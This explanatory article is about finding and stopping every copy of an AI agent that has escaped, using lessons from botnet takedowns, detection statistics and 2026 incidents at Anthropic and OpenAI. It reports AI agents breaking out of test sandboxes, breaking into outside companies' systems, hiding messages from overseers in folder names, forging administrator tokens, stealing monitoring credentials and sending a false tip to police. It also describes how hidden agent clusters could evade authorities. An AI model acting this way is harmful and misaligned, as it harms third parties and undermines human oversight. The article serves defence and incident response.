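The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the patch by January 2009. Each day, a formula in the worm generated 250 new domain names, which every infected machine tried to contact. Defenders had to block all 250, because the worm's makers could send new instructions by registering any one of them.

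In late January 2009, companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. According to AFP's *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (2011), its members included Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. Researchers had worked out the formula, so the group could register or block the names in advance. Defenders directed many of the names to a sinkhole, a server that receives messages meant for a botnet's controllers and records where they came from.

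The group made small errors twice in March, and the makers used them to update some of the machines to a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day. SecurityWeek reported that these included names in 103 national domains, such as .in for India. The registries that run such domains generally had no formal relationship with ICANN, and local laws sometimes made it difficult to block the names.

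The group still cut off the worm's makers, who eventually abandoned the botnet. But it could not clean the infected machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*.

Six years after the defenders set up the sinkhole, nearly a million machines were still infected. Asghari and colleagues estimated a median decline of 37 per cent a year across 62 countries. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall below one.

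Several countries had national programmes in which internet providers notified customers and helped them clean their machines, but these countries did no better than the others. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored notices and others were soon infected again. Some providers may also have thought a botnet without a controller was not worth the expense. An operator who asks strangers to remove an idle copy of an agent could well get the same response.

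### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords from an estimated 500,000 to one million computers, according to the law firm Hunton. The infected computers passed updates to each other, which made the botnet hard to shut down by seizing servers alone.

In May 2014, Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kiev and Donetsk, the Lincoln Daily News reported. The US Department of Justice (2014) obtained one court order to identify the infected computers and another to set up a substitute server for them to contact. The FBI and its partners in more than ten countries then redirected the computers to that server over a weekend, while the criminals tried to keep control. The department said this "freed" more than 300,000 computers.

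A computer freed from the criminals' control could still be running GameOver Zeus. In July 2014 the Justice Department told the court that all or nearly all the active infected computers were out of the criminals' control, according to Help Net Security's *DoJ provides update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker disruption*. Yet late that year, a GameOver Zeus sinkhole recorded messages from almost 1.9 million addresses in six weeks.

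That figure probably overstates the number of machines, because a machine's address can change. Conficker's sinkhole recorded 12 million addresses in the same six weeks, when only about a million machines had the worm. But the figure still shows that many computers were running GameOver Zeus months after the operation. Asghari and colleagues describe the operation as more of a tug of war than a definitive takedown. Brett Stone-Gross, a security researcher who helped the authorities, told eWEEK (*Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*) that nothing prevented the criminals from rebuilding the botnet from scratch.

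### Stopping the program itself

Authorities have sometimes gone further and used a botnet's own communications to stop its program. In 2011 a US court let officials use a substitute server to stop a program called Coreflood on infected computers. The US Department of Justice told the court that the operation had shrunk the botnet by nearly 90 per cent in the United States. Its evidence included a graph of messages from infected computers, but a fall in messages doesn't show that owners had removed the files, because a stopped program sends no messages either.

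In January 2021 an international operation coordinated by Europol and Eurojust took over the servers of Emotet, a program that criminals used to install other malicious software. German police then used those servers to send infected computers a file that would uninstall Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. Each computer used its own clock, so once it had the file it needed no further contact with the police. This resembles passive termination, except that the computer's owner had not agreed to it.

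The FBI identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have had Emotet at some point between April 2020 and January 2021. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* put the number that received the uninstall file at roughly one million. Jérôme Segura of the security company Malwarebytes told Duo, in *Law Enforcement Update Kills Emotet on Infected Devices*, that the police could count the computers that downloaded the file but not those on which it worked.

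Emotet returned in November 2021. Removing it from computers had not fixed the weaknesses that let it in, and its operators could still infect new victims.

### Copies that carry on without a controller

Cutting a botnet off from its controllers prevents new thefts or attacks that need their instructions. It helps much less if the programs can continue by themselves. For example, Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, can spread without a central server because each infected device stores the malicious program and passes it on to others.

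In late 2023 somebody, perhaps the makers of the Mozi botnet or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced the botnet's program and ended its network activity. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier research had found about 17,000 a day in 2022, so either the update missed many devices or the botnet grew back.

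Nobody seems to be operating Mozi any more. During the measurements its program did not change, nobody sent new instructions, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. Half of the infections lasted less than 10.5 hours, but the number of infected devices stayed fairly level because they kept infecting others. Mozi even grew in some places, such as one Pakistani provider's network, where the number of addresses trying to spread it rose from four to 1,014, perhaps because somebody had connected old devices with known flaws.

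An AI agent that has its own weights and credentials could be harder to stop than the Mozi botnet, because Mozi repeats a fixed set of attacks, while an agent can choose new actions to complete its tasks. Blocking messages between copies would prevent them from dividing up work or sharing what they learned, but each copy could continue with its own task list. An agent that calls a hosted model is more like an ordinary botnet, because it depends on a service that somebody can withdraw.

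Blocking communication can also remove the operator's only way to send a stop order to a copy on a stranger's machine. The police kept Emotet's servers running for three months and used them to deliver the uninstaller. They could do this because Emotet ran whatever program its servers sent. An operator with a similar channel should try a stop order before closing it, unless the copies are using it to do serious damage. With an AI agent, the order should go to the code surrounding the model, not to the model itself.

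### Could authorities find hidden clusters?

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, published an analysis in 2024 of what it calls rogue replication, in which agents spread outside human control. It judged that authorities would find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters run by capable agents, although METR's own staff disagreed about the threat. The case for this judgement depends on four assumptions:

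- The agents have their own weights, so no model company can cut them off.
- They can earn or steal enough money to pay for computing power.
- They can buy or rent accelerators without revealing who they are.
- They can keep the clusters separate enough that finding one doesn't expose the rest.

The third assumption is the most disputed. It may be hard to stop an agent from committing online fraud, but it should be easier to stop it from spending the money on accelerators, because it has to buy or rent them from a company. But an agent could recruit people to buy chips in shops, or set up a company that looks like an ordinary AI start-up. Many accelerators are already privately owned, and nobody keeps a complete list of their owners.

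Large clusters are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. A one-terabyte model fits on two servers with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators each, which together draw about 20 kilowatts. An office building can supply that without attracting attention. A thousand such pairs in one building would draw 20 megawatts, which would be very conspicuous. Putting each pair in a separate office would require a thousand rooms, along with deliveries, electricity bills and people to plug in the servers.

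The servers don't all have to be in the same place. A model split between two buildings might have to send about 32 kilobytes between them for each token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. At 1,000 tokens a second, this takes about 260 megabits a second, which a good business connection can carry. The delay between buildings would slow each answer, but the model could work on many answers at once.

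People can reach different conclusions about such clusters because finding some of them is much easier than finding all of them. If there were 100 hidden clusters and authorities had a 5 per cent chance of finding each one in any month, they would find about five in the first month, and the chance of finding none would be only 0.6 per cent. But each cluster would have a 54 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year, so authorities would have practically no chance of finding all 100 by then.

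Authorities would do much better if one discovery led to others, for example through a shared bank account or supplier, and worse if the agents replaced the clusters they lost. It seems likely that authorities could keep hidden clusters from growing very large, but much less likely that they could find every one. Keeping them small would limit the damage, but the operator still couldn't say that all copies had stopped.

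*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that measures such as shutting down servers would be ineffective against agents that can replicate reliably. That claim is too strong for agents that depend on a hosted model or on rented machines that providers can identify. The paper also reports that models at the time had trouble passing identity checks, setting up lasting installations and getting past realistic security. Models have improved since then, but Air and colleagues' experiment didn't test whether copies could stay hidden.

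### Checks on customers and chips

Companies that rent out accelerators could check who their customers are, as banks do, by asking for proof of identity, finding out who owns a corporate customer, and looking into unusual payments. These checks would make it harder for an agent to rent servers. If a provider discovered that an account belonged to an agent, the checks would also help it look for other accounts with the same payment details and pause the machines on all of them.

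An agent could get past customer identity checks by using a stolen identity or having a person rent servers for it. It could also choose a provider with weaker rules, since some have rented out servers with eight accelerators without checking who the customer was. These checks don't help if the agent breaks into a machine that an honest customer has rented.

Another proposal is for accelerators to prove roughly where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip can delay its answer to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer. Measurements from several servers narrow down where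 the chip could be.

A location check could show that a chip has left the country where its buyer was supposed to keep it. It can't identify the building or show what the chip is running, so it wouldn't detect a copy running on a chip in the right country. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also use it to respond from another place. The check works only on chips that support it, and a chip that doesn't respond may be hidden, broken or switched off.

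### Who can order a shutdown everywhere

Organisations can also help each other by sharing incident reports. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, recommends making such reports compulsory wherever organisations run agents under common rules. Otherwise, each organisation may have to discover the same problem for itself. A useful report would include the agent's file fingerprints, the addresses it has used and when it used them. OpenAI sent notices to third parties in 2026. However, a notice only helps if the recipient can act on it, and an agent that reads the report may change its files and addresses.

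On the open internet, reporting is voluntary. More fundamentally, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that no party can enforce a shutdown across organisations once a population of agents is spreading there. The organisation that launched the agent controls only its own systems. Its name may still be attached to what remaining copies do, even if it believes it has shut them all down.

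Past campaigns against botnets support this conclusion, but they also show that organisations can work together without a central authority. The campaign against GameOver Zeus combined US court orders, foreign police and private companies, and the Conficker Working Group persuaded registries around the world to block domain names. Such cooperation takes time to arrange. The Conficker group formed more than two months after the worm appeared, whereas the agent in Air and colleagues' four-machine run made a new copy about every 54 minutes.

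Emergency plans could save some of that time. In 2025 and 2026, RAND and others proposed plans for a loss of control over AI. A practical plan would specify in advance who can declare an emergency, whom to call at each large hosting company, what evidence the company needs, and which court can issue an order at night. It would also need exercises, because phone numbers can go out of date.

A plan can't give a government power over machines in another country, and it may not protect a company that acts quickly and turns out to be wrong. Stock exchanges can halt trading on their own markets, but an agent may be using several companies' systems at once, so a similar halt would need all of them to act together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds that these companies have no forum for arranging this, and that their legal protection is unclear if a halt interrupts other people's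 work. A hosting company may therefore wait for a court order before acting on an operator's urgent request, even if it believes the operator.

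## How sure one can be that none is left

An operator who has stopped an agent may want to announce one of three things:

- Every known copy has stopped.
- The search found no copy.
- No copy exists.

The claim that every known copy has stopped is easy to confuse with the claim that no copy is left, but they need different evidence. For the first, the operator needs a list of copies and, for each one, either a message its host sent after the process ended or confirmation that the host has lost power. This claim stays true even if a copy missing from the list is still running.

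To claim that a search found no running copies, the operator needs a record of which hosts it checked, when, and for what signs. This claim can be true even while copies are still running, because a program that looks for the wrong file name finds nothing on any host.

The third claim covers every host where a copy could run, including hosts nobody has thought of. The operator would have to show that the search covered all of them, that it would have recognised a copy on any of them, and that no copy moved or started in the meantime. An expired lease can replace searching only for copies that depend on the lease and run on hosts that enforce it. For all other copies, the operator can usually offer only a probability that none is left.

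### What a clean sweep is worth

A sweep is clean if it finds no copy. Let p be the probability, before any sweeps, that a copy remains, and let d be the probability that a sweep detects a remaining copy. After n clean sweeps, there are two possible explanations:

1. A copy remains and every sweep missed it. The probability of this is p(1 − d)^n, if each sweep has a fresh chance of detecting the copy.
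2. No copy remains, so there was nothing to find. The probability of this is 1 − p.

The probability that a copy remains is the first figure divided by the sum of both:

p(1 − d)^n / (p(1 − d)^n + 1 − p)

Suppose the operator thinks it equally likely that a copy remains or that none does, and each sweep detects a remaining copy 90 per cent of the time. The probability that a copy remains and two sweeps both miss it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.005. Adding the 0.5 probability that no copy remains gives 0.505, the total probability that both sweeps find nothing. Dividing 0.005 by 0.505 gives a probability of about 1 per cent that a copy remains after two clean sweeps.

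The result depends on the starting probability, p, which is a judgment. With p at 0.9, the same two sweeps leave a probability of about 8 per cent that a copy is still running. An operator who has just discovered an unregistered thirteenth copy should start with a higher p than one whose registry has matched every search so far.

The formula also assumes that the next sweep may well find a copy that one sweep missed. But a copy that runs inside another program's container under an ordinary name may escape every sweep that relies on names. Suppose a tenth of the possible surviving copies are invisible to every sweep in this way, and each sweep has a 90 per cent chance of detecting each of the others.

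| Clean sweeps | Probability that a copy remains, if sweeps can detect any copy | The same, if a tenth of possible copies are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 9 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 2 | 1 per cent | 9.8 per cent |
| 3 | 0.1 per cent | 9.2 per cent |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 9.1 per cent |

If a copy may be invisible to the sweeps, the probability that one remains never falls below about 9 per cent, however often the operator looks. At the start there was a 5 per cent chance of an invisible copy and a 50 per cent chance of no copy. Clean sweeps make a visible copy less likely but don't change the ratio of those two chances, so the probability approaches 5 divided by 55. The figure of 1 in 10 billion is not believable, since a shared blind spot is far more likely than that.

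You can't tell from an average detection rate which column applies. The rate is 90 per cent for a sweep that misses each copy at random a tenth of the time, and also for one that always detects nine-tenths of the possible copies and never the others. A second sweep would find most of the missed copies in the first case and none of them in the second.

### Estimating how many copies a search missed

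If the operator doesn't know how many copies were started, two sweeps can give an estimate. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose the first sweep finds ten copies and the second finds nine, of which eight were also in the first. The second sweep therefore found eight of the ten copies already known, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of all the copies, nine is 80 per cent of the total, which must be about 11:

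10 × 9 / 8 = 11.25

The two sweeps together found 11 different copies, so the estimate suggests that few or none are missing. But with numbers this small, it can't rule out a twelfth copy. If 12 copies were running, two independent sweeps that found ten and nine of them would have exactly eight in common 41 per cent of the time.

The first sweep also has to leave the copies in place, because the second can't find a copy that the operator has already ended. If the agent is too dangerous to leave until a second sweep, the operator can instead run two methods back to back on each host and end any copies only once both have finished. The operator must also freeze migration and be able to tell whether both methods found the same copy.

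Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 20 copies. Ten are easy to find, and each sweep detects each of them 90 per cent of the time. The other ten are well hidden, and each sweep detects each of them only 10 per cent of the time. On average, each sweep finds ten copies, and two sweeps have 8.2 in common, almost all from the easy group. The estimate is then 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12 instead of 20. The overlap is large because both sweeps find mostly the easy copies, and the formula gives a lower total when the overlap is larger.

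The estimate can also be too high. If one method finds mainly copies with their own weights and the other finds mainly copies that call a hosted model, few copies appear in both results, and the formula overestimates how many were missed. The same happens if a copy changes its name between the sweeps and the operator counts it as two copies. These errors lead to unnecessary searching, which is less serious than stopping too early.

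Neither sweep covered the 40 hosts that didn't answer, so the estimate of 11.25 applies only to the other 960. Scaling it up to 1,000 hosts, which gives 11.7, assumes that copies are as common on the 40 as on the rest. That may be wrong, because the agent may have been working mainly on the rack that lost its connection.

### What happened when researchers counted botnets

Security researchers' counts of infected machines depend heavily on the method. In *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) measured the same botnets in several ways and got widely different sizes. The largest counts exceeded 450,000 when they counted the names that infected machines used, but were around 100,000 when they counted network addresses.

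A botnet could infect more than 100,000 machines over its lifetime, but usually only a few thousand were connected at one time. Machines joined and left constantly, and the control servers could handle only a limited number of connections. Only 52 per cent of the botnets studied published membership data that researchers could count directly.

An operator can make the same mistake with an agent. If copies restart often and get a new name each time, a day's logs may contain 60 names when only 12 copies ever ran at once. An operator who has confirmed that 12 have ended might then search for 48 that never existed separately. Copies that share an identifier or a network address cause the worse error of counting too few.

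In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013) compared two ways of counting infected machines in botnets without a central server. Each infected machine in such a botnet keeps a list of others. A crawler requests one machine's list, then requests the lists of the machines on it, and so on. A sensor is a computer that researchers add to the botnet to wait for infected machines to contact it. The researchers placed their sensors three weeks in advance, then ran both methods for the same 24 hours.

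In one version of the Sality botnet, the crawler found 22,351 addresses and the sensor found 912,090. The crawler missed most of the botnet because many infected machines were behind home routers or firewalls that blocked incoming connections, and other infected machines rarely passed on their addresses. The blocked machines could still contact the sensor because they opened the connection themselves.

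Both methods found 19,583 of the same addresses, so capture–recapture gives a total of about 1.04 million. Rossow and colleagues didn't make this calculation, and it assumes that the sensor was equally good at finding machines that accepted incoming connections and machines that blocked them. The sensor found 88 per cent of the crawler's addresses, but few of those belonged to machines that blocked incoming connections. If the sensor was worse at finding such machines, the total was higher.

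False records can distort the estimate much more. For one network of the ZeroAccess botnet, the crawler collected 271,534 addresses and the sensor 294,871, with 147,780 in both sets, which gives an estimate of about 542,000. But Rossow and colleagues suspected that many of the crawler's addresses were invalid. Only 46,512 of them replied to the crawler, and the sensor had found 44,062 of those. Replacing the crawler's full list with the addresses that replied lowers the estimate to about 311,000.

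Machines also changed addresses, which made them harder to count. In the Zeus botnet, where each machine had a permanent identifier, 19 per cent of the identifiers appeared at more than one address within a day. The sensor recorded 193,495 addresses but only about 140,000 identifiers. Up to 25,000 new machines joined in a day, so the population changed during the count. The researchers describe their combined results as reasonable lower bounds.

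An operator's sweep of hosts is like a crawler, because it contacts machines from a list and depends on their answers. The log of a service the agent uses is like a sensor, because the copies contact the service themselves. The operator should keep that log running after revoking the agent's keys, since it also records refused requests.

### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records for security tests in which its Claude models had reached the open internet and broken into real systems. The tests were supposed to run without internet access. Anthropic searched transcripts, not hosts, to find out whether such incidents had happened. The transcripts record a model's reasoning, its commands and their results. Although Anthropic wasn't looking for copies that were still running, it had to decide what to check and recognise what it was looking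 for, as an operator conducting a sweep must.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April.

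Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, from January. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that it had relied on an agentic search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. In an agentic search, an AI agent chooses what to look at as it goes, so it may not apply the same test to every record. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR for an independent investigation, and found the incident when it scanned the missing set.

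Anthropic's account suggests that the miss happened mainly because its search did not cover every run with internet access. The company had identified 141,006 runs as possibly having access, but others had it too. People reading all 141,006 transcripts would not have found an incident in any other run. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* attributes the miss to Anthropic's reliance on AI, which may be part of the explanation.

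The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to ITPro, the model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it another machine's network address. It tried to abandon the task, but an error in the test software prevented this. It then broke out of the test environment, gained administrator access to somebody else's machine and collected more passwords. It stopped when it used up its token allowance.

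After finding this incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

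Finding all four again is some evidence that the new search worked, but four is a small number. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. These four may also have been easier to recognise than any that remained, because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search and the first search had already found three.

Anthropic's September statement also covered only incidents of "similar or worse severity", so it would be wrong to read it as saying there were no other incidents. On 28 September, Anthropic discovered that a model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic described this and other newly reported incidents as much less severe, so they don't contradict the statement.

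The affected organisations had not raised the alarm either. The two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*). An operator shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that no copy is running.

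Searching transcripts is easier in one respect than searching hosts, because transcripts stay where they are. The missed set of transcripts was still there in August, but a missed copy of the agent could have moved several times by then or started other copies.

### Making a clean result more convincing

**Combining methods with different blind spots gives more certainty.** Suppose a tenth of the possible copies are invisible to a search of process lists, and a tenth are invisible to a search of network traffic. If these blind spots are unrelated, only 1 per cent of the possible copies are invisible to both. If the probability that a copy remains starts at 50 per cent, repeated clean results from both methods can then lower it to about 1 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for one method alone.

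Two search methods may miss the same copy, such as a sleeping one with an ordinary name. If both use the same list of hosts, they will also share any gaps in it. A second team can help by drawing up its own list, perhaps from bills and network records. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents, so it could find cases missing from the records Anthropic chose.

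**Planting test copies gives an estimate of the detection rate, d.** A test copy is a harmless program that leaves the same signs as the agent but has no working keys and can't copy itself. Somebody outside the search team places, say, 20 of them on randomly chosen hosts and keeps the list secret until the sweep is over. If the sweep finds 18, the best estimate of d is 0.9.

With only 20 test copies, the true detection rate d could easily be as low as 0.7. Two clean sweeps would then leave about an 8 per cent chance that a copy remains, instead of 1 per cent. Even if the sweep finds all 20 test copies, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that d is above 0.86. If it finds all of 60 test copies, this limit rises to 0.95.

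The operator should sweep twice for the same 20 test copies. If each sweep misses two at random, the chance that both miss the same two is 1 in 190. If both do miss the same two, the sweeps almost certainly share a blind spot, and a third sweep of the same kind would be pointless.

Test copies measure detection only in the hiding places somebody thought of, so they should include some that are asleep, some with changed names and some inside other programs' containers. Testers could also put a copy on a newly rented server that isn't on the searchers' list, to see whether the searchers find unlisted hosts. Anthropic could have run a similar test by putting an invented incident among transcripts that the search was not expected to cover.

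Afterwards, the operator has to remove all the test copies and leave them out of the count. Rossow and colleagues had to do something similar when they found that two other parties were crawling the Zeus botnet under made-up identifiers.

**A record that the agent could write is not enough to clear a host.** Such records include the agent's own log and status reports, and readings from a host it has taken over. Even an accurate record of what the agent wrote can mislead a searcher. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

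Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In another of the incidents, Anthropic found that the monitor would probably have missed an internal research model if it had not written about the harm it had caused. The commands and their results alone weren't enough to make the monitor flag anything. So an agent's own account is worth reading for signs of trouble, but a reassuring account isn't a good enough reason to stop searching.

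The risk on unreachable hosts should be reported separately, because an operator can't tell from a combined figure where further work would help most. Suppose two clean sweeps have reduced the probability of a copy on 960 hosts to 1 per cent, and the probability of one on the 15 hosts that still haven't responded is estimated from location records at 30 per cent. If the two probabilities are independent, the chance that a copy remains somewhere is about 31 per cent. A third sweep of the 960 would reduce this only to about 30 per cent, while sending a technician to switch off the 15 would reduce it to 1 per cent.

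## What happened at AI companies in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

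OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one particular flaw. The agents ran in containers without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared server called Artifactory. They found flaws in Artifactory and used it to send each other messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face.

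All the copies described ran on OpenAI's own systems, as did the agents' surrounding code. At Hugging Face, the agents ran a small script that fetched new commands every five seconds. Neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers describe weights leaving the company and running elsewhere, so the case can't show whether anyone could find and stop an agent that had escaped that way. Stopping agents on machines it controlled was an easier task, but OpenAI still needed several attempts. Stopping every agent at OpenAI would also have left the scripts in place at Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access itself on 13 July, six days before OpenAI began its final shutdown.

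| Date | What OpenAI did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Investigated an alert and let the test continue | The agents, their message board and two administrator accounts they had created |
| 5–7 July | Took Artifactory offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed testing | Models that had learned to misuse the server, and flaws that OpenAI didn't know about |
| 19–20 July | Stopped and blocked the test, removed accounts and began rebuilding the cluster | Other work that used the same family of models |
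| 23 July | Recorded the whole family as shut down | One version of the model with little traffic |
| 29 July | Shut down that version | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |

### The alert of 27 June

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board on Artifactory and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

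The monitoring tool had worked and the responders had found the right cause, but the decision about what to do next was wrong. ExploitGym tasks involve attacking software, so the staff probably expected to see signs of an attack. Still, a pause would have done little more than delay some tests or require repeating them. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. The company is also working on software that ends a test if nobody responds to such an alert. This resembles an expiring lease, except that the countdown begins only after a monitor raises an alert.

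OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. The 27 June alert had given people much more time than that.

### Why the stop of 5 July did not last

Late on 4 July, the load from the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable. The next day responders found an unauthorised administrator account, along with add-on programs that let the agents run commands on the server. They took Artifactory offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. By 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC) they had a rebuilt server running, without the shared credential that the agents had exploited and with the known flaws blocked.

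Tests resumed on 7 July. At 12:06 a.m. on 8 July, an agent reached the internet again through Artifactory, and that afternoon agents started a new message board. They had left notes in files on the old board, but on the new one they wrote messages in the names of folders, which they could create with the permissions they needed to install packages.

OpenAI replaced the server and then launched agents on the same kind of test. One of the models had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. Part of what made a return possible was therefore in the model's weights, which rebuilding a server does not change.

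The tests also continued to give agents a reason to cheat. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Poor communication was part of the problem. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it, or understand its importance, in early July. They could remove the accounts and plugins they had found without asking why hundreds of separate agents might be working together.

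### The stop of 19 and 20 July

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents took over one of OpenAI's hosts, created a new administrator account and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. A delay of a few hours can therefore leave an operator with many more accounts and credentials to revoke.

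Over the following hours OpenAI used most of the methods an operator has on its own systems:

- **Stopping and banning.** Responders ended the active runs and, by 20 July, had blocked anyone from starting the test again.
- **Removal and revocation.** They ended six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. One of these accounts had existed for about eight hours.
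- **Cutting the network.** They initially denied all outbound connections from the containers in which research agents ran.
- **Rebuilding.** They wiped and reinstalled the hosts they knew agents had taken over, and began to rebuild the whole cluster, its database and its storage.

Rebuilding the whole cluster is slow and expensive, but it removes even the pods and accounts that nobody has found, as long as the operator doesn't copy them back from the old storage. To remove them one by one, the operator has to find them all first.

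The figures of six, 311 and 22 are counts of what responders removed, and OpenAI gives no independent total to compare them with. Some pods and storage volumes that agents had created were already gone by 17:11, before the first stop, and the timeline doesn't show who deleted them. Responders began to stop runs at 17:37, before the ban was complete. Finishing the ban first would have been safer, though OpenAI doesn't report that any run started in between.

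### Access without a program left in place

One of the runs on 19 July showed how an agent can regain access even when no earlier program is still running. On 13 July, agents had stolen the key that Artifactory uses to sign access tokens, including administrator tokens. They left key material, the means of decrypting it and code for forging tokens in parts of the server's cache that anyone could read without a password.

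Six days later, agents in a separate run found this material. They ran on a different model from the two used in the Hugging Face break-in. They decrypted the key and signed a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted.

This didn't require any agent from 13 July to still be running, so a search for leftover processes would have missed the cause. Cancelling the forged token from 13 July wouldn't have helped either, because the new agents could sign another as long as Artifactory accepted the old key.

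The leftover material let a new agent continue from where others had stopped, even though it wasn't a stored copy that someone could start an agent from. An operator who wants a stop to last should also look for what the copies wrote in places that future agents can read, including caches, shared folders and message boards. These files may look like ordinary data, so discarding the shared storage may be easier than searching it. OpenAI began rebuilding its storage and removed Artifactory from this research environment.

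### The version found on 29 July

By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work involving the family of internal research models had stopped, and it had locked the weights. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) from the same family.

OpenAI describes this checkpoint as "low-traffic", but doesn't explain what the checkpoint had been doing or how OpenAI found it. A model that receives few requests uses little computing power and leaves few log entries, so it is easy to overlook. For those six days, every copy OpenAI knew about had stopped, but this one was still running.

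The order of events also shows why the scope of a stop needs to be defined. On 25 July, two days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a model to get answers) related to the main research model and models derived from it. It isn't clear how much of this work was still running. The first shutdown may have covered only some uses of the models, or left out the derived models.

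OpenAI then moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. In late July, the company said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model (Quartz, 2026). These steps apply to stored copies.

The company is developing a tool to find and halt tests across all its systems by type of work, type of agent, or task. This should make a response much faster in its first hours. But the tool will find only work that carries the right label, and someone could easily forget to list a little-used checkpoint.

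### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI during three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI limited their investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or the 19 July attack on its own systems. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, but the account of the shutdown still comes from OpenAI.

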